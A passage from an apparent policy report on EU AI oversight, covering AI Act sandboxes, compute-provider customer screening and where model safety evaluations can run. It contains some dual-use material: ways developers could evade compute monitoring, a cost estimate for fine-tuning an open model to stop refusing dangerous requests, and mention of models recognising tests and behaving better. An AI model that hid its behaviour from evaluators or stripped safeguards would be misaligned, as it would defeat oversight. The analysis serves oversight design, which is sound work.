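When testing reveals a significant risk, Article 57 requires the participant to reduce it. If no measure reduces it enough, the authority can suspend the test or the company's participation, temporarily or permanently, and must inform the AI Office. If the software often missed fractures in small children, for example, the authority could ask the start-up to exclude them from the trial, and stop the trial only if that did not solve the problem. The draft also lets the authority suspend a project when the company breaks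 the agreed plan or gives good reasons for wanting to stop.

At the end of the sandbox, the company can receive two documents. The written proof lists the activities the company completed successfully and the legal requirements that the authority evaluated. The exit report, due within two months, adds how the two sides resolved the main legal questions, any serious incidents, and lessons for similar cases. The authority publishes the full report only if the company agrees, but it may publish key findings that are not confidential even if the company refuses. The EDPS asked the Commission to clarify whether the rule on key findings applies only after such a refusal.

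### What a participant gains and what it still risks

Neither document is a declaration of conformity, in which a provider formally takes responsibility for a high-risk system's compliance with the Act. According to the draft, leaving a sandbox gives a product no presumption of conformity and no official approval for sale. The X-ray start-up would still need a conformity assessment, probably by a notified body. However, Article 57 requires notified bodies and market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale, to take the documents positively into account and speed up the assessment to a reasonable extent. The start-up gains time and better evidence, and it can correct mistakes before they become expensive.

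Article 57 of the AI Act shields sandbox participants from administrative fines for breaches of the Act if they keep to the sandbox plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith. The protection extends to other EU laws, such as data protection law, only if the authority responsible for that law took an active part in the supervision and gave guidance on compliance.

The company remains liable for harm to others. If, during the trial, the software led a hospital to send home a patient with a broken hip, the patient could still claim compensation under the ordinary rules. The company must also comply with any law that the sandbox doesn't cover.

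Some regulatory sandboxes temporarily suspend particular legal requirements, as The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) explains. The AI Act's sandboxes mainly offer advice and protection from fines. That protection does little for the makers of high-risk systems until December 2027, because most of their duties, and the fines for breaching them, do not apply before then.

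### Personal data and divided supervision

Hospitals took the X-ray images to treat patients, so the start-up needs a separate legal basis to train a commercial product on them. Article 59 of the AI Act allows companies in a sandbox to reuse personal data for certain systems in the public interest, under strict conditions. Health is one of the areas it covers, so the start-up might qualify, but a company that builds software for sorting job applications probably would not.

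The EDPS warned that companies could wrongly assume that joining a sandbox gives them a right to process personal data. Joining gives no such right outside the cases in Article 59, and the EDPS asked the Commission to say so in the regulation. It also wanted each plan to state which categories of data the company may use and how it will protect the people concerned.

The EDPS also objected that an AI authority can suspend a test because of risks to fundamental rights, including privacy, although the data protection authority usually knows more about privacy. The EDPS found no explicit guidance on when the AI authority should consult the other bodies, and called for a duty of mutual assistance.

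The AI Act already required national authorities to involve the data protection authority in supervising any part of a project that uses personal data. The final text of the AI Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), addressed part of the criticism the EDPS had made four months earlier. It requires the Commission's implementing regulation to contain detailed rules on this involvement and on coordination between authorities. It does not specify which view prevails if the two authorities disagree, and it does not change the need for a legal basis.

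North Rhine-Westphalia wants to be the first German state with its own AI sandbox under the Act. In *Gerangel im Sandkasten*, the legal scholar Botta (2026) supports the idea but criticises the draft for separating supervision in the sandbox from later market surveillance. The draft also splits data protection supervision, and Botta sees no benefit in this. Botta expects disputes over who is responsible, and more legal uncertainty than innovation.

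The X-ray start-up would risk one authority approving its approach and another objecting a year later, when the product is on sale. Under the Commission's draft, the sandbox authority must give market surveillance officials further information about the system if they ask for it. That would help the officials understand the earlier advice but would not oblige them to agree with it.

### The new deadline and the missing implementing regulation

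The AI Act originally required every Member State to have a national sandbox running by 2 August 2026, but few were ready. The AI Omnibus moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026), the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. A country can still meet its obligation by setting up a joint sandbox with others.

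The Omnibus also allows, but does not require, the AI Office to open a sandbox at EU level, and it sets no deadline. Small and medium-sized companies would have priority, along with small mid-caps, which are companies that have recently outgrown the small-business category. The law firm CMS, writing about the original proposal, expected this sandbox to operate from 2028.

Other changes make testing easier both inside and outside sandboxes. A sandbox participant that wants a real-world trial can now include the trial plan in its sandbox plan. Outside sandboxes, the Act previously allowed real-world trials only for high-risk uses such as recruitment. The Omnibus extended this to high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and Member States may also allow such trials for products like cars and aircraft. The X-ray start-up could therefore run its hospital trial without joining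 a sandbox, if it met the separate conditions for such trials. It would not have to compete for a place, but it would give up the regulator's advice and the protection from fines.

The implementing regulation appears to be unfinished. The European Commission took public comments on the draft until 13 January 2026, according to its *Regulatory Sandboxes*, and consulted the EDPS in February. Marcelin reported in spring that the Commission had not adopted the regulation, and no adopted version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The draft now needs revising because it still contains the old deadline and does not cover the AI Office's sandbox, which did not exist in law when the Commission wrote the draft. The Omnibus also added governance to the subjects the regulation must cover.

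Member States therefore have less than eight months to open their sandboxes, and may have to design them before they know the common rules. Companies also have little time. If the X-ray start-up's sandbox opens on the deadline, 2 August 2027, and the start-up applies that day, it may wait until November for a decision. If the project then takes six months, the exit report could arrive in early July 2028, leaving a notified body hardly any time to use it before the duties for high-risk AI in medical devices begin a month later. Companies with stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, have even less time, because their duties begin in December 2027, four months after the sandbox deadline.

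### Links to AI Factories and testing facilities

Article 58 of the AI Act requires authorities to direct companies in sandboxes, where relevant, to the sectoral testing facilities and to services such as help with standards and certification. The article does not mention AI Factories.

The Commission's draft would require authorities to cooperate with AI Factories as well as testing facilities, use existing public infrastructure, and, where appropriate, supervise a sandbox project inside one of these sites. The X-ray start-up could then fine-tune its model at an AI Factory and have a TEF-Health laboratory measure its errors, while the same authority followed both stages. This would correct a weakness of the testing facilities, because the regulator would see a bad result that the company might otherwise keep to itself.

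However, the draft only loosely connects sandboxes to AI Factories. It reserves no computing time for companies in a sandbox, so the start-up would have to apply to EuroHPC separately, with a different form and timetable. It also doesn't require users of an AI Factory to enter a sandbox, so a company could train its model on the same machine without supervision.

### Spain's twelve systems

Spain had the first working AI sandbox under the Act. It opened in 2025 and took in 12 high-risk AI systems, according to Marcelin. In December 2025 the Spanish AI authority, AESIA, drew on this experience to publish guidelines that help companies comply with the Act. The guidelines probably matter more than the 12 places, because any company can read them, while sandboxes of the same size in all 27 Member States would supervise only 324 systems at a time across the EU.

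Marcelin gives no results for the companies, such as whether they reached the market sooner. The Commission's draft would allow authorities to ask former participants whether the sandbox had helped, but answering would be voluntary. It would also require authorities to publish annual reports.

Most countries were far behind Spain. Marcelin cites an August 2025 count by the researcher Deirdre Ahern, who found five countries actively setting up a sandbox, four that had announced one and 16 that had not communicated any plans.

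Germany began with a simulation, in which the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal data protection commissioner and the digital ministry of the state of Hesse worked through the sandbox procedure with two medical AI products. It started in May 2025, and the final report came out in March 2026. The project produced a guide to the high-risk requirements for AI in medical devices, which would be useful to the X-ray start-up. But the three public bodies spent about ten months on two cases, partly because they were still learning the procedure. A regular sandbox would have to work much faster to serve many companies.

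The EU-funded project EUSAiR ran larger pilots from October 2025 to June 2026. Companies of any size and sector could apply. The project had room for up to 90 cases in real or simulated environments, but fewer companies may have taken part.

### Uneven resources and the choice of a lenient regulator

Member States must give their authorities enough resources to run a sandbox, but Marcelin warns that some will get more than others. Germany, the EU's largest economy, already has a staff shortage. *Bundesnetzagentur (BNetzA): Aufsicht ohne Aufseher* (Moraht, 2026) reported in August that the federal government planned no extra posts for the regulator's work on digital services and platforms, despite the regulator's new tasks under the AI Act and other laws. The regulator now has far fewer staff than it is calculated to need.

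A small authority can share a sandbox with a neighbouring country, and the Commission may offer it technical support, advice and tools. The draft would also let an authority prioritise a few sectors each year. These measures would make better use of the available experts but would not fund more of them. An authority without enough staff would probably admit few companies or supervise them lightly.

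Marcelin raises the possibility that providers will choose whichever country's sandbox is least strict. Article 58 makes this more tempting, because participation in any national sandbox must have the same legal effects across the EU. If the X-ray start-up found its own country's authority too demanding, it might apply to a more lenient one abroad and use the resulting documents at home.

The draft is meant to make the sandboxes more alike. It sets common selection criteria and common contents for the plan and the exit report, and directs authorities to take account of templates from the European Artificial Intelligence Board, in which the Member States coordinate. These rules standardise the paperwork better than the quality of supervision, because two authorities can fill in the same template after very different amounts of work.

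A better safeguard is that the exit report does not certify the product. A notified body that received a thin report could ask for more tests, and market surveillance authorities could still act against a dangerous product. The protection from fines is harder to defend against abuse, since it depends on following the authority's guidance, which may be lenient. Nobody yet knows how often companies would exploit this, and in August 2025 they had only one working sandbox to choose from.

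On 4 December 2026 the Member States also agreed common principles for all regulatory sandboxes, not only those for AI. The Brussels Times reports that the text covers conditions for taking part, participants' liability, cross-border schemes, and procedures for stopping experiments that fail or could cause harm. It also encourages joint guidance on how to evaluate sandboxes. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the Commission's proposal for the text as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up and build a shared culture of innovation. Because the text is a recommendation, countries face no penalty for ignoring it.

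### Which systems a sandbox can oversee

National sandboxes are best suited to companies that want help with new high-risk products, such as the X-ray tool or software that screens job applicants. The regulator can see such a product before it goes on sale and measure its errors in the setting where people will use it.

Sandboxes are much less suited to overseeing the most capable models. The Act defines a sandbox as a place for AI systems, meaning finished or nearly finished products such as a chatbot or a diagnostic tool. The general-purpose model inside a product falls under separate rules, which the AI Office enforces. If the start-up built its tool on an American company's model, the national authority could study how often the tool missed a fracture. But the American company would not be a participant and would not have to explain how it had trained the model.

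The EDPS suggested organising some sandboxes by technology as well as by sector. Its example was large language models, which invent facts and show bias in many industries. Regulators running a sandbox for hospitals alone might record such errors without finding their cause. A sandbox for a technology would let regulators examine the model more directly, though what they could examine would still depend on who applied.

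An EU-level sandbox would get closer still. It could admit the AI systems that the AI Office already supervises, including a chatbot that a European laboratory builds on its own model or on one from another company in its group. But the AI Office's remit over such systems excludes some areas, including regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. A national authority would therefore still supervise the X-ray tool, even if the start-up had trained the whole model itself.

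In principle, a sandbox could cover the training of such a chatbot, because the Act allows companies to train systems there before they reach the market. Most of the Act's other duties do not yet apply at that stage. A start-up using a public supercomputer could invite the AI Office to follow its work from the beginning.

The largest developers have less reason to join a regulatory sandbox. Participation is voluntary, smaller companies have priority, and a developer that releases a new model every few months may not want to wait three months for a decision. It would also be showing an unfinished product to the authority that can later fine it. Protection from fines might persuade a few of them, but a developer with something to hide would not apply. For the most capable models, the AI Office's power to demand access for an evaluation is more useful than a sandbox because it doesn't depend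 on the developer's consent.

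## Screening users and monitoring large training runs

Developers can choose not to join a sandbox, but they need a very large computer to train a very large model. The computer's operator knows at least who is paying, how many chips they use and for how long. Some researchers therefore want computing providers to check their biggest customers and report the largest training runs to governments. The Gigafactory tender includes part of such a scheme, although EuroHPC wrote it to protect Europe's security and autonomy rather than to detect dangerous models.

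### Who checks the users of a Gigafactory

Every Gigafactory must screen requests for access to any of its chips. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) expressly apply this duty to capacity that a cloud company rents in bulk and resells, whatever the commercial arrangement. Anchor customers can be exempt from the sovereignty conditions, but the people who buy computing time from them must still go through screening.

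Screening users will be awkward in practice. Suppose an American cloud company rents 10,000 chips at a site in Portugal and sells time on them to 300 customers. The site's operator has a contract only with the cloud company, which runs its own service and is responsible for its customers' data. To screen the 300, the operator would have to get their names from the cloud company or rely on the cloud company's own checks. The cloud company may not want to give its customer list to an operator that competes with it in selling computing time. EuroHPC leaves bidders to propose a screening method.

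The site's Public Governance Body, which represents its public funders, must approve access for users from outside the EU only if the access agreement might raise concerns about the EU's strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security. This depends on someone noticing the concern first, usually the operator, which receives the requests and loses a customer if the body refuses.

The Council of the EU also requires non-EU users to meet the same conditions as non-EU members of a consortium. These conditions can exclude companies whose participation would harm the EU's security. In principle, they don't apply to companies from a country that has signed a cooperation agreement with the EU on Gigafactories, so a government could negotiate easier access for all its companies.

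After a site opens, the Public Governance Body regularly reviews what types of users it has and how the operator screens them. If the screening is weak, the body may suggest further measures, but the tender doesn't let it impose them. It can veto other decisions, including a change of ultimate ownership, moving critical assets out of the EU, and a significant change in the site's strategic purpose. If a site planned to stop serving European companies and work mainly for one foreign laboratory, the body could probably object to the plan as a significant change in strategic purpose.

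EuroHPC's Governing Board needs at least 75% of all votes to make decisions about each of these bodies, and each country's voting weight depends on how much it pays for the site. A country that provided most of the national money could therefore block a change in how the body works. It might well do so if stricter supervision threatened a project it had spent years attracting.

Bidders have little reason to offer more than adequate screening. Screening is one of seven items in a criterion worth 15 of the 100 technical points, and the technical score makes up 40% of the first part of the evaluation. If EuroHPC weighted the seven items equally, screening would account for less than one point in 100 in that part. Screening is a minimum requirement, so EuroHPC can reject a bid without it, but the difference between a good system and a mediocre one will hardly affect the ranking. EuroHPC still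 lists the call as open, so no operator has had to apply these rules yet.

### Grounds for turning a user away

The 2026 regulation and the tender's screening provisions allow refusal of a user on grounds of security, public order or the EU's strategic interests, but neither makes the danger of a model a reason for refusal. EuroHPC also bases the approval rule on a clause of the framework contract it will sign with each consortium, and that contract or a site's hosting agreement could add other grounds.

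A broad reading of "security" would cover a model that gives detailed help with making a biological weapon, wherever its developer is based. But it would not solve the problem, because the Public Governance Body would still never review a reckless laboratory in Lyon, though it might review a careful one from outside Europe.

The tender does address safety elsewhere. The ready-made AI services in Layer 3 include guardrails, which are filters that block harmful requests or answers, and tools for checking compliance with the AI Act. These help users such as a town hall that wants a safe chatbot, but a developer that rents only the chips and trains its own model doesn't have to use them.

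### Treating computing providers like banks

Know-your-customer rules require banks to verify who their customers are and report suspicious activity. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government apply similar rules to companies that rent out large amounts of computing power. At the time, US export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips but not from renting them through the cloud. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on renting, partly because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any moment, which gives more control than selling chips that can't be recalled.

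Under their proposal, the checks would begin only above a threshold of total computing, which the government would review regularly. The provider would identify the customer's directors and its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who controls the company or at least a quarter of it, and check this information against official registers. It would also ask for a general description of the project and for details of anyone to whom the customer sublets computing time, which would help with the resale problem at Gigafactories.

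The provider would then watch for changes, such as a customer seeming to train a new model after saying it would run a finished one. It would report customers who matched a high-risk profile set by the government. Possible warning signs include unclear funding and a request for far more computing power than the leading models have needed.

Egan and Heim suggested setting the first threshold at about the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, so that the rules would affect only a handful of customers. This should limit the cost of checks, since very few companies train models of that size and few providers can supply the computing they need. By contrast, financial institutions in the United States spent an estimated $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in 2022, partly because they have to check so many people.

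Banking also shows how such rules can fail. From 1972 to 1985, US regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, but evasion rose too. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers split their money into smaller amounts. A Public Governance Body that can only suggest better screening may have as little influence as those early regulators, unless the contracts include penalties.

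*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) expands the idea into four roles for computing providers. A provider would protect models from theft, record how much computing each customer used, verify customers' identities and some facts about their work, and restrict access for those who broke the rules. The proposal also covers companies that train models in their own data centres, because a large technology company could otherwise avoid the checks by using its own computing.

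Of these four roles, the Gigafactory tender covers protection best. It asks for a certified information security system, or at least a dated plan for certification, and for separate zones for sensitive work. It also provides a basis for record keeping by requiring operational data and system logs to stay in the EU. Its rules on verification and restriction concern who a user is and do not require checks on how much computing a training run uses.

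### What governments have adopted

The United States took up part of the proposal early. In Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, President Biden directed the Commerce Department to require cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report when one trained a highly capable model. The department published a proposed rule in January 2024. Heim and colleagues wanted the government to extend the checks to domestic customers, since a dangerous model could just as easily come from an American company. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

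In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer, including domestic ones, who used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

The EU instead requires developers to report. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. Because developers plan and pay for large runs in advance, the notification should often arrive before training ends.

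This system is weak because the Commission has to rely on developers to come forward. A developer that had not released its model might also argue that it was still doing research, which the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes. If computing providers reported their largest customers, the AI Office could compare that list with the notifications it had received and ask about any customers that were missing. Each report would need only the customer's name and the amount of computing, which the operator already has.

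### How long it takes to reach the threshold

A single large site with modern chips can perform 10²⁵ operations in days. If an H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training, as assumed earlier, one chip would need 10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 6.9 million hours. The run takes about 6.9 million GPU-hours however many chips share the work, provided each chip sustains that speed.

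| H100-equivalents in use | Comparable site | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | A small commercial cluster | 289 days |
| 24,000 | JUPITER | 12 days |
| 40,000 | Large Gigafactory at opening | 7 days |
| 75,000 | Medium Gigafactory at full size | 4 days |
| 100,000 | Large Gigafactory at full size | 3 days |

One customer will rarely have a whole site to itself. With 7,500 chips, a tenth of a full-size medium Gigafactory, the same run would take about 39 days. At €2 per chip-hour, it would cost about €14 million, which is too expensive for most start-ups but affordable for a well-funded laboratory.

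These short times make the operators' annual usage data nearly useless for catching a run in progress. A run that finished in the first week of January 2030 might not appear in those data until the end of January 2031, and it wouldn't appear at all if the developer had bought the computing time commercially.

It would be better to check before the run begins. Egan and Heim note that contracts often state how much computing the customer is buying, so the provider can often see in advance that a project will cross the threshold. If a customer adds to its order in stages, the provider would have to keep a running total and start the checks before the total reaches the threshold. Public authorities would already have some warning of very large runs in their own share of the computing time, because they have to arrange the use of a single large block of chips with the consortium. The tender requires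 no similar notice for commercial customers, who will use most of the site.

The checks would also have little effect on small firms, by the same calculation. A grant of 50,000 GPU-hours, the most a company can get through Fast Lane, provides about 7 × 10²² operations, or 0.7% of the threshold. Even a project that used its maximum of 339,000 GPU-hours a month on MareNostrum 5 for a full year would reach only about 60% of the threshold, if the chips performed at the same rate.

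The winner of the Frontier AI Grand Challenge is a likely exception. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, a model with 400 billion parameters crosses the threshold after about 4.2 trillion training tokens, and a developer would probably want to use more. The winner must already promise to comply with the AI Act. EuroHPC could therefore require reports on runs above, say, a tenth of the threshold without adding paperwork for Playground or Fast Lane users.

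An operator that knows only the number of GPU-hours can't calculate the exact number of operations, because some developers use their chips more efficiently than others. An H100's theoretical peak is about 10¹⁵ operations per second in a number format commonly used for training. At that rate, a run would reach the threshold in 2.8 million GPU-hours. A badly organised run at 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip would need almost 14 million. An operator could start its checks well before 2.8 million GPU-hours and ask the few customers concerned for their own estimates.

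### What an operator can see

To bill correctly, an operator must know who the customer is, which chips they used and for how long. The operator usually also knows how the chips are connected, since customers specify this in their orders. Routine operation produces other technical data, such as how busy the chips are and how much traffic passes between them.

These data can help distinguish training from inference. A large training run typically keeps thousands of closely linked chips busy for days or weeks, while the load from a chatbot rises and falls with the number of people using it. In 2023, Egan and Heim warned that it was not always clear whether a customer was training a model or running one, because both can take a great deal of computing. A few months later, Heim and colleagues thought that providers could probably develop methods to recognise the training of a very capable model,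 but they listed evasion among the unsolved problems. A developer that knew what the operator was looking for could disguise its run, perhaps by pausing it at irregular intervals, though that would leave expensive chips idle.

Billing records and chip activity don't show what a model is learning. If two companies each rent 8,000 chips for a month, one to train a translation model and the other to train a model on the genomes of dangerous viruses, their bills could be identical and their chips might behave in much the same way. Each company can describe its project, but the provider can't easily check the description. According to Heim and colleagues, a provider can't verify what data went into the training, or whether the developer ran a particular safety evaluation, without direct access to the customer's code and data.

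How much an operator could find out also depends on the service it provides. At Layer 1 of a Gigafactory, an expert customer brings its own software, and the operator mainly sees hardware in use. At Layer 2, the operator supplies the tools that track experiments and register finished models, so it may hold records of a model's size and training history. At Layer 3, the operator hosts the models itself. The developers of the most capable models are likely to prefer Layer 1, where the operator sees the least.

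Companies have good reasons to keep operators from seeing their data and models. A model's weights, the numbers set during training, may be worth more than the rest of the company, and training data may include patients' records. EuroHPC wants industry and public administrations to bring their most sensitive work to the Gigafactories, and it promises them exclusive control over their data and models. If operators routinely inspected customers' files, many of them would stay away.

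The tender's scoring principles even reward bidders for confidential computing, which makes inspection harder. It keeps data encrypted in memory while the chip works on them, so that even the operator can't read them. This protects a hospital's data from a dishonest employee at the data centre, but it is equally effective at shielding a reckless developer from inspection.

Confidential computing might eventually help with oversight too. The hardware can produce a signed statement of which program it has run. A developer could use this to prove that it had run a required evaluation on a particular model, without revealing the model or its training data. Heim and colleagues think providers may be able to offer such proofs, but only after further research. EuroHPC could ask Gigafactories to take part in trials, since they will need the hardware anyway.

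### Private clouds, split runs and small jobs

Gigafactory rules apply only at Gigafactories, so a developer that disliked them could rent chips from a private data centre in the same city or build its own. At the H100 rate, the 200,000 chips that xAI had in Memphis in 2025 could perform 10²⁵ operations in about a day and a half. Heim and colleagues want countries to adopt such checks together because developers could otherwise move to wherever the rules are weakest.

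Checks at public facilities still have some use despite this serious limit. A European laboratory that depends on free or discounted public computing time would probably accept a short questionnaire in return. Commercial customers have more choice, and a consortium that must sell nearly nine-tenths of its hours will not want to be the only provider in Europe that asks difficult questions. For commercial customers, an EU law covering every large data centre would work better than a condition in the Gigafactory contracts. The Gigafactories could test the procedure first.

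A developer could also stay below a reporting threshold by splitting its training run across sites, as bank customers did with their deposits. Training one model at several distant sites at once is hard, but the developer could much more easily train at one site for a week, save the model and continue at another. The data needed to resume training a 400-billion-parameter model might take up around six terabytes. EuroHPC expects each Gigafactory to have a connection of 5 to 10 terabits per second, which could in theory transfer that data in about ten seconds.

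Each operator would then see only part of the run. Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information about their customers, but they warn that US competition law may restrict this. EuroHPC has an advantage because it deals with every AI Factory and will have a contract with every Gigafactory. It could add up each user's hours across the network, although it would need the operators to report commercial customers' hours. A developer that used a second company as a front would be harder to detect, which is why the proposals include checks on owners as well as names.

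The amount of computing used to train a model is also an imperfect sign of how dangerous it is. As training methods improve, developers can build an equally capable model with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold will miss more of the models that matter. Egan and Heim note that some small, specialised models raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons. They accept that their scheme would not catch these, because a threshold low enough to include them would cover so many customers that the reports would be little use.

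Changing an existing model takes even less compute. Someone could download an open model with 70 billion parameters and fine-tune all its parameters on 100 million tokens so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. By the same rule of thumb, this would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 29 GPU-hours. Eight chips could finish in under four hours, for about €60. One Fast Lane grant would cover more than 1,700 such runs, and running the altered model afterwards might need only a few chips.

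No computing provider could investigate every customer who spends €60. The developer that first trains and releases the model is much better placed to reduce this risk, because it can test before release whether a little fine-tuning would make the model dangerous.

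## Whether public facilities can host safety evaluations

A developer is well placed to test its own model, but it gains from a good result, so someone outside the company should check. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new model could break into a hospital's computer network. The evaluator needs the model, preferably including a version without the filters that block harmful requests, because a criminal might get around the filters. It also needs chips to run the model through thousands of attempts, a simulated hospital network that the model can't leave, and staff who know how real attackers work and have no ties to the developer.

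AI Factories and Gigafactories can meet some of these needs much better than others.

| What an evaluation needs | What a public computing site can supply |
|---|---|
| Access to the model | None if the model is closed, a full copy if its weights are public |
| Computing | Enough for most tests |
| A secure environment | Separate zones at future Gigafactories; many users share the existing supercomputers |
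| Expert staff | Mainly specialists in supercomputing and data |
| Independence from the developer | Good for outside models, weaker for models the site helped to train |

### Closed models and the power to demand access

The best-known American models are closed, which means only the developer and its chosen partners can run them. Everyone else sends questions over the internet to their servers, which return the answers, so an evaluator needs few chips of its own. A public supercomputer could host a simulated hospital network or run a second model that grades the answers, but it would not help if the developer refused access.

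Under the AI Act's *Article 92*, as published by the European Commission, the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance when the information it has requested isn't enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its Scientific Panel. The office must consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board before an evaluation. A request for access to the model must state its legal basis, purpose, deadline and the fines for refusing. Before making a request, the office can open a structured dialogue with the developer about its own tests and safeguards, which may settle some questions without a formal demand. Article 92 does not require the office to test every model before release.

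The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under the regulation, the Commission can ask for access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and can ask to inspect and change the state of the system while the model is running. This access may equal or exceed what the developer's own employees have. Evaluators could use it to switch off a filter, or to look inside the model for signs that it has recognised a test and is behaving better than usual.

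The Commission may also set minimum response speeds. If a developer's model answered only ten questions a minute, a test with 100,000 questions would take a week. In practice, this makes the developer supply much of the computing, so the AI Office does not need a supercomputer to test a closed model.

Developers may also have to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. Otherwise the developers could read the test questions and train the next model to do well on them.

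The regulation's articles on evaluations don't specify where evaluators must run the model. Evaluators could presumably ask for a copy of the weights and load it onto a European machine, but they would have little reason to if they could work on the developer's servers, and the weights could then be stolen from either place.

An evaluation can lead the Commission to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and a breach of the Act seems likely on first examination. The operator of a public computing centre can only end its contract with the developer.

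### Who would carry out the tests

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in late July that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers were about to take effect. A month earlier, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). The figures of 36 and over 40 may differ because they count vacancies or temporary staff differently.

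Either staff count is small for the work. The European Commission lists five kinds of large-scale harm that providers of the most advanced models must address: cyberattacks, manipulation of people, AI escaping human control, violations of fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, nuclear or radioactive material. Thirty-six people split equally would be about seven for each kind of harm, including managers, and they have to cover every developer whose models fall under these rules.

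More staff should arrive in 2027. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the two units that enforce the rules, one for compliance and one for the risks of advanced models, have 71 people in total and expect about 40 more posts. Filling them all would bring the total to about 111, well below the 160 supervisory staff that the think tank Pour Demain recommends by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The posts may also take time to fill. The title of Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* indicates that the office has had trouble recruiting.

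The office can also call on the Scientific Panel, whose 60 independent experts the Commission appointed for two years in June 2026. According to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), they advise on systemic risks, which models pose them and how to evaluate them. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can appoint a panel member as an evaluator without an open call. It normally invites applications from other experts, and it may keep a standing list to avoid repeating the process each time. The AI Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on the safety and verification of AI-enabled systems, as its lead scientific adviser.

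Outside experts must be independent of every AI provider. Before appointing an expert, the Commission considers any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with providers, and any contracts with them during at least the previous 12 months. It also checks whether the expert can keep confidential material secure. The developer can object to an expert who fails the criteria but cannot veto the appointment.

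These rules are sensible, but they shrink a pool of qualified testers that Lawfare describes as small, because people often learn to test advanced models by working for the companies that make them. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU.

The AI Office therefore also relies on evaluators whom the developers bring in. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that companies can sign to show compliance, requires signatories to involve qualified independent evaluators and to give the office any reports the evaluators write. The office plans to score these evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It discussed a proposal with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements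 for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Some of the experts asked for clearer criteria on financial and managerial independence, which matter a great deal when the company being evaluated pays the evaluator.

### Evaluators inside the company

A test just before release shows how one version of a model behaves but reveals little about the months the developer spent training it. In an embedded evaluation, outside evaluators work with a developer over a longer period, with roughly an employee's access to its internal models, systems, staff and documents. The AI Office will hold an online workshop on the method in January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*.

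The office is asking for proposals on most of the practical details, including whether evaluators should see training data, records of how the company uses its models internally, and reports of past incidents. It also asks how long evaluators should stay, what they may publish, and on what grounds the developer could delay or black out part of a report. Evaluators who spend a year in a company may come to depend on its goodwill, so the workshop may also discuss rotating them and making them wait before they take a job there.

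Martino Lena reports in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories. Access currently depends partly on each company's decisions. Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the British AI Security Institute before release, and a few days later committed to accepting embedded evaluators.

Martino Lena argues that access alone isn't enough because developers make judgements that look like technical details. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, it counted refusals as successes, assuming the model was able to help but unwilling. Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 hacking tasks, fails 50 and refuses 20. It scores 50% under OpenAI's rule but 30% if refusals count as failures. OpenAI's rule is the cautious one because it avoids mistaking reluctance for inability, but two companies that chose different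 rules would publish scores that can't be compared. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to keep a public list of the points at which developers make such choices, so that developers have to explain what they chose.

An evaluator with full access could partly settle the matter by training the model to stop refusing and then having it repeat the 20 tasks. Doing this with a closed model requires the developer's cooperation or a decision by the Commission, but an evaluator needs only enough chips to do it with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download.

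### Open-weight models on public machines

Public supercomputers are well suited to testing open-weight models. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. A common type of AI chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs 13 chips. Two eight-chip servers can hold it, with about 280 gigabytes left for the text it is processing. At two bytes per parameter, the model would need 25 chips, which takes four such servers.

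Running two servers for a week uses 2,688 GPU-hours, which would cost about €5,400 at the €2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier. A university could afford that without a public machine. Some tests need far more computing because they are long or look for something rare. The estimates below assume the two servers together process 5,000 tokens a second, though the real speed depends heavily on the model and the software.

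| Test | Assumed size | GPU-hours |
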